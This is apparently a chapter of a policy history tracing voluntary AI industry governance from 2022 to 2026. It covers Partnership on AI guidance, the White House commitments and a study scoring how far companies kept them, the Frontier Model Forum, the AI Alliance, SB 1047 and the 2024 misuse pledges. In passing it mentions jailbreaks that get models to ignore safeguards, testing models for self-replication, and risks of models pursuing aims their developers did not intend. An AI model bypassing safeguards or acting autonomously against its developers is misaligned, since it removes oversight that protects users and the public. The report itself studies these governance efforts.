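The guidelines are more demanding for more capable models. Partnership on AI advises the developer of a specialised open model to test it internally and publish its main ingredients, but does not call for outside evaluation. All 22 guidelines apply to a frontier model offered through an API. Its developer should describe the planned tests and safeguards before development begins, start with smaller versions and give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time. Partnership on AI provides no checklist for frontier models with open weights. It instead advises their developers to begin with staged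 rollouts and restricted access, and to consider opening the weights once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards.

The guidance placed no well-known product in its strictest category, frontier models. It listed GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude and Llama as advanced, and its only example of frontier models was "extremely large multimodal models". This was convenient for the companies in the working group, since the most demanding rules would apply only to their future models. However, the definition could later cover their products, because one of its tests is whether the developer lets the model execute commands or act directly in the real world, as today's AI agents do.

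For an advanced open model such as Meta's Llama, the guidance recommended that the company have outsiders evaluate the model before release and test whether further training could remove its safety features. It also recommended publishing details of the model, such as its size, architecture, computing power and approach to training data. The company was to write instructions for developers, prohibit harmful uses in the licence and build in safeguards that users could not easily remove. After release, it was to watch public feedback for signs of misuse and set up a way to report incidents. The guidance acknowledged that the company could stop supporting the model but could not withdraw it from people who had built on the weights.

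Meta had already done much of this when it released Llama 2 three months earlier. It published the model's size and training compute, a guide to responsible use and a list of prohibited uses, but described the training data only as coming from publicly available sources. Safeguards were harder, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. The revised version of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) acknowledges that malicious retraining can limit safeguards built into a model. It adds that a licence is hard to enforce once copies circulate, and that a strict one may push users towards models with fewer restrictions. The revision therefore extends responsibility to companies that adapt, host or build products on open models.

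Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of the Partnership's board, praised the first version of the guidance as help for "companies like ours" in choosing between open and closed releases. She did not name a practice that Meta would adopt. The Partnership planned to publish yearly case examples of the guidance in use, but its web page still lists them as a future step. Outsiders cannot tell whether the guidance changed any release until companies report how they used it.

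### What companies did, and which practices spread

OpenAI opened ChatGPT, the biggest release of the period, to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It did not stage the release as it had with GPT-2, although that March it had described starting with a small user base as part of its approach. OpenAI could argue that customers had already been using similar models through the API, and it could still change or withdraw ChatGPT because the model stayed on its servers. Still, the launch meant that every developer had more to lose by being cautious, and Microsoft and Google both announced competing chatbots within ten weeks.

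Restricting access to weights proved difficult. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and intended to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner increased the chance of a leak. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2's weights openly and allowed commercial use. A company that wanted to keep control had to keep the weights to itself, which also made it easier to charge for access.

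By the end of 2023, the big providers of hosted models published usage rules, monitored for violations and trained their models on human feedback. Joint guidance recommended all three practices, but OpenAI had adopted them before it helped write any such guidance. The practices also helped sell the models. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human feedback to follow instructions. It said that it had developed them for long-term safety research, and that customers then overwhelmingly preferred them to the original models. Its rate limits, meant to curb spam, also helped customers control their spending. Some of these methods came from safety research, but commercial need better explains how widely they spread.

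Documentation spread less evenly. OpenAI published a model card with GPT-2 and a system card with GPT-4. Such documents are useful to customers as well as critics, while details of how a model was built are useful mainly to researchers and competitors. OpenAI withheld those details for GPT-4, including the computing power used in training. In 2021, after a project that OpenAI helped to start, the Partnership had asked researchers to report the computing power they used. Its 2023 guidance, whose working group included an OpenAI employee, again listed computing power among the information to publish. Even for frontier models, the guidance exempted only information that could cause harm, so OpenAI's concern about competitors would not have qualified.

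## 2023: the White House commitments and how far companies kept them

Nobody held companies accountable for following the deployment guidance they wrote in 2022 and 2023. In July 2023, seven developers went further and made eight promises to the US government about testing, security and openness. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. Journalists and researchers have since compared the public text with what the companies did.

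### How the pledges came about

Two public appeals preceded the White House commitments. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) did not. On 30 May, all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not ask developers to pause training or take any other specific action.

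Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May 2023, and President Biden announced voluntary commitments from AI companies on 21 July. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the administration had little power to compel companies, but they could start keeping a promise immediately. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the commitments had no fixed end date. Nobody withdrew them when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

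### What the companies promised

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Inflection, a chatbot start-up. Eight more signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Stability AI, the data-analysis company Palantir, and Scale AI, which prepares training data. Apple signed in July 2024, after announcing its Apple Intelligence features. Elon Musk's xAI never signed.

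| | Promise | Was it new in July 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have staff and outside experts red-team models for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias | Partly. Leading developers already red-teamed, but few covered the whole list |
| 2 | Share information on dangers and attempts to get round safeguards, and set up or join a forum for safety standards | Mostly |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders | Mostly not. Companies already had a commercial reason to |
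| 4 | Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes for harmful model behaviour, no for ordinary software bugs |
| 5 | Mark AI-generated audio and images, and build tools to recognise them | Mostly, though work on a shared standard began in 2021 |
| 6 | Publish a report on each significant new model, with its limits and test results | Partly. Some developers already published such reports |
| 7 | Research bias, privacy and other risks to society | No |
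| 8 | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already tested their models before release, and asked whether the pledge would make them publish anything they would rather hold back. The eighth promise was the easiest for a company that sells AI. The privacy group EPIC summarised it in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) as "greater deployment of advanced AI systems".

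The July commitments were narrower than the announcement suggested. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Meta, which had released Llama 2 three days earlier, could have kept releasing models weaker than GPT-4 without being required to red-team them or report on them publicly. In September the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. This made more sense for signatories such as IBM and Cohere, whose language models were well behind GPT-4.

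Ee and O'Brien noticed two larger omissions. The companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to make its weights public. A company could discover that its model helped people make biological weapons, report this and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments. The promise to mark AI-generated content also left out text, which is harder to watermark.

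Some of the commitments called for outside scrutiny, but Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) reported that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. An academic study made the first attempt at something like an audit.

### The scores

To score the 16 signatories, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the commitments' wording. They used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. They read the companies' reports, policies and model documentation, then ran an automated search for each indicator at each company to find what they had missed. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

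The companies earned 53% of the points on average (two versions of the study's abstract give 52% and 54%). OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each had 67%. Most of the others scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Small gaps between companies mean little, since Anthropic and Microsoft tied with OpenAI at 83% in an earlier version of the results, and Microsoft's score then fell by ten points although its conduct had not changed.

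| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |

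The study's abstract gives a lower average for the security of model weights, 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The researchers concluded that Palantir did not develop frontier models and gave it full marks by default. This raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. The 17% figure is the better guide, since Palantir had not shown that it secured anything. Among the companies with models to protect, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 67% each. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Meta had written that it intended to have such a programme, but the researchers found no evidence that it did.

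Scores within a single commitment could also vary widely. On information sharing, every company belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement to give the government non-public information. Both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers made what seems a strict judgment that it covered what AI can do and left out its limitations and effects.

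The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Inflection's score supports this, since it signed in the first round but scored 37%, much like the smaller companies in the second.

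### How one promise became a score

In the first commitment, companies promised a detailed red-teaming regime using independent experts for all major releases. For the external red-teaming indicator, Wang and colleagues required a company to describe an organised exercise devoted to outside testing and to explain what the outsiders did. They did not count bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

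OpenAI passed because it had set up a network of outside experts to help assess its models, and Anthropic passed because it had described how biosecurity specialists tested its systems. Microsoft failed because it reported building capacity for external red-teaming but did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its models. Salesforce had held two external exercises and IBM had hired a company to test its Granite model, but neither published enough detail to pass.

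Eight of the 16 companies passed. Four of them, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, passed only because they had taken part in a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023. About 2,200 people at the event tried to make language models from eight developers produce false, biased or dangerous answers. Scale AI supplied the testing platform.

The event let far more people test the models than a company could recruit privately, but awarding the point for it was generous. It lasted a few days, and the companies had promised a testing regime for all major releases. The researchers assessed Cohere on Command R+, Nvidia on Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which all came out in 2024, so nobody at DEF CON could have tested them. For other indicators, the researchers gave no credit for one-off initiatives, such as a Microsoft series about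 AI and global problems. Without these four points, the average for red-teaming would fall from 35% to 27%.

This doesn't make the study unreliable. The researchers published the reason for every score, so anyone can spot a poorly justified one. But a company that paid for private tests and described them briefly could score lower than one that attended a convention.

### Secret compliance

The study measures disclosure, so companies received no credit for commitments they kept but did not disclose. Wang and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that the commitments were public and prominent, that the companies say they support transparency, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

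The companies promised in the first commitment to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, so the researchers are too generous to them in treating only the sixth as a promise to publish. Ten of the 30 indicators fall under these two commitments, and a company that publishes nothing on those ten has broken its word, however careful it is in private. The 16 companies earned 56% of the points on these indicators, hardly more than their average on all 30, so legitimate secrecy can't be the main reason for their modest scores.

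Companies most often left the least flattering material out of their public reports. Only five companies published evaluations of severe risks such as chemical or biological weapons, and five published the results of adversarial tests. Google described three kinds of external testing of its Gemini model but not what the testers found.

Half the companies scored zero on the fourth commitment. Secrecy is a poor excuse here too, because people have to know about a bug bounty to respond to it.

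The choice of flagship models could also have made some scores too low. The researchers assessed Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that was not clearly more powerful than GPT-4. Under the July wording, Microsoft arguably did not have to report on it. They assessed Google on Gemini 1.0, which Google had replaced with newer models by the end of 2024. The researchers accept that the pledge may also have covered other models.

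### The one-year reviews

MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions in July 2024 by asking the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken the same measures anyway. Merve Hickok, an AI policy expert quoted in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, saw "some good practices towards their own products" but far too little on governance and rights.

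Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* looked more closely at how well companies carried out the commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety efforts, told the publication that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often did so weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. These programmes arguably still complied because the commitment was so loosely worded. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the first commitment specifically lists self-replication. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which might be a precursor. That is a reasonable start, but Meta had promised to test for self-replication itself.

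The two assessments conflict on OpenAI's bug bounty. Stein-Perlman said that it excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties, partly because they believed it had extended the programme to cover such problems. OpenAI could have changed the rules between July and December 2024, but Wang and colleagues cite a source from 2023. If Stein-Perlman was right, OpenAI's score of 83% is slightly too high.

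OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, raises a more serious concern. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal tests into a single week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and said, "We basically failed at the process." This is only one person's account. None of the study's 30 indicators would detect such a problem, because they measure whether a company tested for certain risks and published the results, not whether it left enough time to act on them.

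In September 2024 David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, told the US Senate that companies behave this way because when one tries to be responsible, a less responsible one takes its place. His example was Facebook's decision in 2018 to show fewer viral videos, which he said left an opening for TikTok. Harris called the White House commitments positive but insufficient. Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that the companies maintained they were working to fulfil the commitments, while former employees and board members were warning legislators.

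The example is imperfect because TikTok had reasons to succeed that had nothing to do with Facebook's restraint. Harris's reasoning also supports joint pledges, as long as competitors keep them.

### Which changes can be traced to the pledges

The clearest case is Google's bug bounty. In October 2023, three months after the pledge, Google extended the programme to attacks specific to generative AI and presented this as a way of carrying out the White House commitments. The change matched the wording of the pledge but was modest, because the programme excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic also cited the commitments in August 2024 when it expanded an invitation-only bounty, which did reward people for finding jailbreaks.

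The Frontier Model Forum is the next best candidate for an effect of the pledge. It launched five days after the pledge, too soon to have been set up in between, so the founders must have planned it while negotiating the pledge or earlier. The government's request may still have decided the timing or, as Ee and O'Brien suggested, reassured the companies somewhat about antitrust law. Either would count as an effect. The companies' later agreement to share information on threats grew out of the forum, so the pledge deserves some indirect credit for that too.

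The evidence on watermarks is mixed. Google, OpenAI and Amazon joined the steering committee of C2PA, the standard for tracing pictures and videos, in 2024. By the end of that year, six of the eight signatories that made image or audio models were on the committee. But the White House pledge was one of several pressures on companies. Adobe and Microsoft had already helped found C2PA in 2021, and by 2024 companies also faced elections in many countries and a new European law that would require such marking.

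Red-teaming and public reporting, the practices the pledge is best known for, are harder to credit to it. OpenAI had already used outside experts to test GPT-4 and published a system card with the model in March 2023. The DEF CON event took place three weeks after the companies signed, but the White House had announced it on 4 May. The pledge may have encouraged slower companies to catch up. Researchers could test this by scoring what each company published before July 2023 on the same 30 indicators, since most of the old model cards and policies are still available.

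On the security of weights, no such comparison is possible for the ten companies that published nothing relevant.

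## 2023 to 2026: the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, admits only frontier developers. That December, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a much larger coalition that promotes openness in AI, including open weights. Fortune (2023) placed the Alliance in the open camp, opposite OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which kept their models closed. The two camps were never fully separate, and Meta joined the FMF in May 2024.

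### How the FMF works

The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board. Chris Meserole, previously of the Brookings Institution, has been executive director since October 2023. In the founding announcement, reposted on Longterm Wiki, the companies also promised an advisory board. In September 2024 the FMF still wrote in the future tense about this board, which was to include people from universities and civil society. The companies therefore seem to have run the FMF for its first year without formal outside advice.

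Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list that runs to July 2026, contains no notice of a seventh member.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be about a year behind the leader and still qualify. Applicants must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for assessing them, support outside evaluations and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

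The FMF's most demanding membership criterion is evidence of a safety review that may delay or suspend a model's deployment. A company can meet it without having delayed a deployment, and the evidence goes to the FMF, so the public cannot judge it. The published criteria include no procedure for expelling a member. The FMF is therefore well short of a self-regulatory organisation. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that three of its members plan a separate standards authority.

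### What the FMF publishes

In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had workstreams on biology, cyber risks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks, according to its *Updates*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) also lists information-sharing, which members have had an agreement on since March 2025. The FMF's AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, announced grants of more than $5 million to 11 recipients in December 2025, according to a notice copied on Longterm Wiki.

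By the end of July 2026 the FMF had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The earliest brief, from October 2023, defined red-teaming. Most of the 2024 and 2025 briefs concern how to test models for dangerous capabilities and where to set limits. The 2026 briefs cover newer problems, such as the security of AI agents, distillation, and whether developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

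The technical reports cover how to put safety frameworks into practice, including assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, using outside assessors and managing cyber risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) explains why frameworks cover only a few dangers. A risk belongs in a framework if AI adds substantially to what existing tools such as search engines allow, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible.

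Three kinds of risk come close to consensus among the members:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- advanced cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure;
- autonomous behaviour, such as a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend or fully automating AI research.

Every member's framework covers at least two of them.

Members then ask whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. Meta gives the example of PhD-level proficiency in biology, if it could help someone develop a biological weapon. If the model has such a capability, the company must decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or train it further.

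The hardest problem in the report is choosing a baseline for the remaining risk. A company can use a fixed standard from some past date, or it can count only the risk its model adds to what is already available. The FMF leaves the choice open, noting that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, while counting only added risk could let overall risk rise gradually.

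That is a large gap in guidance on when to stop. Under the moving standard, a company could release a model it would have withheld a year earlier, simply because a competitor had since released something similar. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 in 2019 had the same weakness. Open weights make the problem worse, because later developers can continue to treat a published model's capabilities as already available.

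In more practical work, the Frontier Model Forum has published a shared method for rating the severity of bypasses of a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon, which helped develop it, said the industry previously had no agreed way of doing this. If companies use the method, they will be able to compare incidents that each previously graded in its own way.

### Whether the guidance changed what members do

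Anthropic published its frontier AI framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, but the FMF's first brief on what a framework should contain appeared in November 2024. By then every member had signed the Seoul commitments, which required a framework by February 2025. Meserole writes in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* that the FMF has played "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks", but these dates support a more modest claim.

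Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which published their first frameworks that February, are the most likely to have used the FMF's advice. The Seoul deadline explains when they published, but the brief or conversations in FMF workshops may have influenced what they wrote. A researcher could test this by comparing their frameworks with those of Seoul signatories outside the FMF, such as Cohere or Nvidia.

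No member is known to have changed a test, a threshold or a release date because of FMF guidance. This is partly because the FMF's technical reports mainly survey what members already do, so a member can usually agree with them without changing anything. The reports do give outsiders a common vocabulary for comparing companies whose frameworks use different names for the same things.

### The AI Alliance and its case for openness

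More than 50 organisations joined IBM and Meta in launching the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023. They included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, Stability AI, NASA, the European physics laboratory CERN and many universities. The Partnership on AI also took part. In its launch text, the AI Alliance promised tools for evaluating models, a catalogue of vetted safety tools, open models in many languages, and educational material for the public and policymakers.

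The AI Alliance makes two arguments for openness. The first is that open weights make AI safer, because outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and help fix them. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and now advises the Alliance, makes the second argument, that a handful of private companies should not control a technology on which so much knowledge and infrastructure depends.

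The analyst Andy Thurai told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the launch looked like "more of an attention-seeking headline than anything concrete". The Alliance has produced a fair amount since. The AI Alliance's *Blogs* include a 2024 introduction to AI trust and safety, a benchmark for models that interpret geographic data, and software for testing AI agents. This is useful engineering, but little of it concerns the severe risks the FMF focuses on.

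In June 2025 the Alliance split into two linked non-profits, a research and education body and a trade association for advocacy, according to the AI Alliance (2025). The Alliance had 195 member organisations in 29 countries by February 2026, according to IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026), and more than 200 by April. Anthony Annunziata of IBM chairs both bodies. A Meta representative co-chaired them when they were set up, but as of August 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* lists nobody from Meta on either board.

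The Alliance's main project in 2026 is Project Tapestry, an attempt to build a frontier model without a frontier developer. The Alliance launched it on 8 April (AI Alliance, 2026). Institutions in different countries train a shared model on their own data and exchange only the updated weights, and each may then build its own version of the model. Sites in India, Australia and the United States completed a first trial on 1 September.

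The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports mixed results, and the Alliance deserves credit for publishing the failures. Training continued when a site lost its connection, but when the sites combined their weights half as often, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site, which had faster hardware, finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from the Australian site. Training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

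The Alliance plans a small base model by the end of 2026 and, if it can find the computing power, data and money, to attempt a frontier-scale model from summer 2027. Tapestry is so far an experiment in training methods and does not yet compete with frontier developers.

| | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Frontier developers that meet its safety criteria | Companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies, by invitation |
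| Members | 6 | More than 200 |
| Cost | Fees, for at least three years | Staff time or other resources; dues for companies in the trade association |
| Main risks named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, autonomous AI | Concentrated control, dependence on closed models, regulation that blocks open ones |
| Open weights | No brief or technical report on the subject | Supports them |
| Dealings with government | Technical comments to federal agencies, testimony to Congress; says it does not lobby | Campaigned against a state bill; its trade association plans advocacy in Washington |

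### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, best shows how the groups differed. It would have placed safety obligations on developers of the most powerful models and on the cloud companies that supplied the computing power, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down.

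The AI Alliance opposed California's SB 1047 in May 2024. Its main objection was that developers cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The bill offered an exemption for safer models, but the Alliance thought hardly any would qualify, because developers had to account for what experts might make a model do through further training. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked legislators to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of model development or, failing that, to hold developers responsible only for what they controlled.

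Legislators met part of this demand by amending the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. When the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom, the AI Alliance still wrote that its concerns from May remained, and supported a veto. It argued that the bill would burden open development and make people more reliant on proprietary systems. The bill still included some liability for open models, but the amendment had addressed most of the shutdown objection.

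The FMF stayed out of the argument over SB 1047. All five of its published comments went to federal bodies, and none was about the bill. This meant the FMF did not have to choose between its members, who disagreed. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Three of the FMF's six members were on the same side as the Alliance, though for partly different reasons. OpenAI wanted federal regulation and warned in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

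Anthropic's letter to Newsom is the most informative of these documents because it covers both the bill's benefits and its problems. The company had asked for amendments and got many of them. It concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). It still worried that state guidance and mandatory audits might interact badly, and that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had happened.

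Its main reason for support was that voluntary safety frameworks were not enough. Some companies had none, and others were vague about theirs. Nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its framework or test results, and neither the public nor lawmakers could check its claims. This argument is hard to dispute, and it came from a founding member of the FMF, the body set up to spread good practice voluntarily.

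Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he objected that it focused on the largest models and ignored smaller ones and risky settings. CSET adds that observers also pointed to heavy lobbying by technology and venture capital firms. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers (detailed in Morrison Foerster's *At the Frontier*, 2025). Anthropic supported that bill too.

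### Meta in both groups

Meta, a member of the Alliance, joined the FMF in the same month that the Alliance published its statement against SB 1047. It can belong to both because the FMF requires members to assess severe risks but does not forbid them to publish model weights. Under its own framework, Meta rates a model by the catastrophic harm it could enable under the planned type of release, whether closed, limited or open. A company can therefore accept the FMF's list of dangers and still publish most of its models.

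Other members also combine open and closed development. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all released smaller open-weights models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given software to the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains open tools for AI agents. The main disagreement is over the weights of the most capable models, and a company's membership of either group does not reliably predict what it will do with them.

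Meta has become less committed to publishing model weights. It released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but that July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights, and said it hoped to open later versions. The AI Alliance still listed Meta, its most important developer, as a member in July 2026. But LeCun had left to start his own company, Meta no longer had anyone on the Alliance's boards, and IBM provided the leadership.

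### Protecting incumbents and avoiding severe misuse

The Alliance's supporters suspect that safety rules written with the help of big closed developers will protect those developers. According to Fortune (2024), opponents of SB 1047 argued that it could concentrate power over AI in a few rich companies and stifle start-ups. The Alliance's trade association now raises money by warning companies that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open models.

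The FMF's structure gives some grounds for this suspicion. Six large companies fund and govern it and decide what counts as good practice, while start-ups that build on open models are not represented. The companies also submit their views to the agencies that write federal guidance.

SB 1047, however, is a weak example of a bill that favors incumbents. Wiener called it a light-touch bill, and Anthropic noted that it largely exempted smaller developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought it, which would be odd if it favored them. The Alliance argues more convincingly that small companies would suffer indirectly if liability deterred large ones from publishing models. But the Alliance also has incumbents among its members. IBM, Intel and Oracle sell hardware or services to companies that use open models, so they have a commercial interest in openness, just as OpenAI has one in keeping its weights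 private.

Open coalitions, in turn, face the criticism that they avoid the question of severe misuse. The AI Alliance's launch text mentions safety many times but does not name weapons or cyberattacks among the dangers. In its statement on SB 1047, the Alliance objected that further training "could introduce almost anything to the model". This is a reasonable objection to a legal test, but the ease of retraining is also the main reason to worry about open weights.

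The Alliance replies that open source has historically been the more secure way to develop technology. The comparison with software is only partly convincing. When outsiders find a bug in an open program, its maintainers can publish a fix that users want to install, but a person who wants a model's help with a weapon has no reason to install a safer version. Regulating how models are used has a similar limit, because such a person is already breaking the law.

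The Alliance has given misuse some attention. The AI Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* lists comments on a federal draft about managing misuse and on a federal inquiry into open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration ended that inquiry in July 2024 by recommending that the risks of open models be monitored but that the models not yet be restricted, because it judged that the evidence did not then justify restrictions. This reasoning supported the Alliance's position for the models of that time but applied much less to later ones.

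The AI Alliance presents Tapestry as a way to train models with no single authority over the training run, and plans to have a board of contributors from many countries govern the project. If Tapestry ever reaches the frontier, the question of whether to withhold a dangerous model will be harder to avoid. If tests showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the board would have to agree to withhold it from the institutions that had trained it, even though each would already have a copy of the weights.

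## 2024: pledges on elections, child safety and intimate images

In 2024 AI developers and other technology companies signed three agreements, each about a single kind of misuse: deceptive election content, child sexual abuse, and nonconsensual sexual images. The 2023 White House commitments had covered topics ranging from weapons to cancer research. The narrower scope of the 2024 agreements should make them easier to check, and perhaps easier to keep.

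| | Election accord | Child-safety principles | Image-abuse commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 February 2024 | 23 April 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| Announced by | Companies at the Munich Security Conference | Thorn and All Tech Is Human | White House |
| Signatories | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Arm, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection, LinkedIn, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI, Snap, Stability AI, TikTok, Trend Micro, Truepic, X; later Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia, Zefr | Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI; Invoke from July 2024 | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI |
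| Reporting duty | General promise of transparency, with no date or format | Publish progress regularly | None |
| End date | End of 2024 | None | None |

### The Munich election accord

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It excludes text, as well as models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

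The companies promised to take eight steps. They would develop ways to identify AI-generated content, assess their models for election risks, look for deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it. They would also share good practice with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education.

Most of these promises require only effort. Companies were "seeking to detect" deceptive content and "exploring pathways to share" tools, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word. The vagueness probably helped win over such a varied group, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*.

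A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It used three sets of company statements: replies to a letter that Senator Mark Warner sent in May 2024, updates on the accord's website that September, and answers to its own request in December. In that request it asked all 27 signatories to list the specific actions they had taken under each numbered commitment and to link to public evidence, and twelve answered.

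Warner did better, getting some information from 85% of companies, but fewer than half posted an update on the website. Companies that reported covered about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded on all three occasions.

The quality of the answers varied. Google told Warner about election information panels and €25 million for media literacy and fact-checking. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but did not describe how they worked. The count of twelve replies is generous, because in the emails published by the Brennan Center (2025), ElevenLabs answered the same day with a link to an update from October, and Amazon described its red-teaming and watermarks without mentioning elections.

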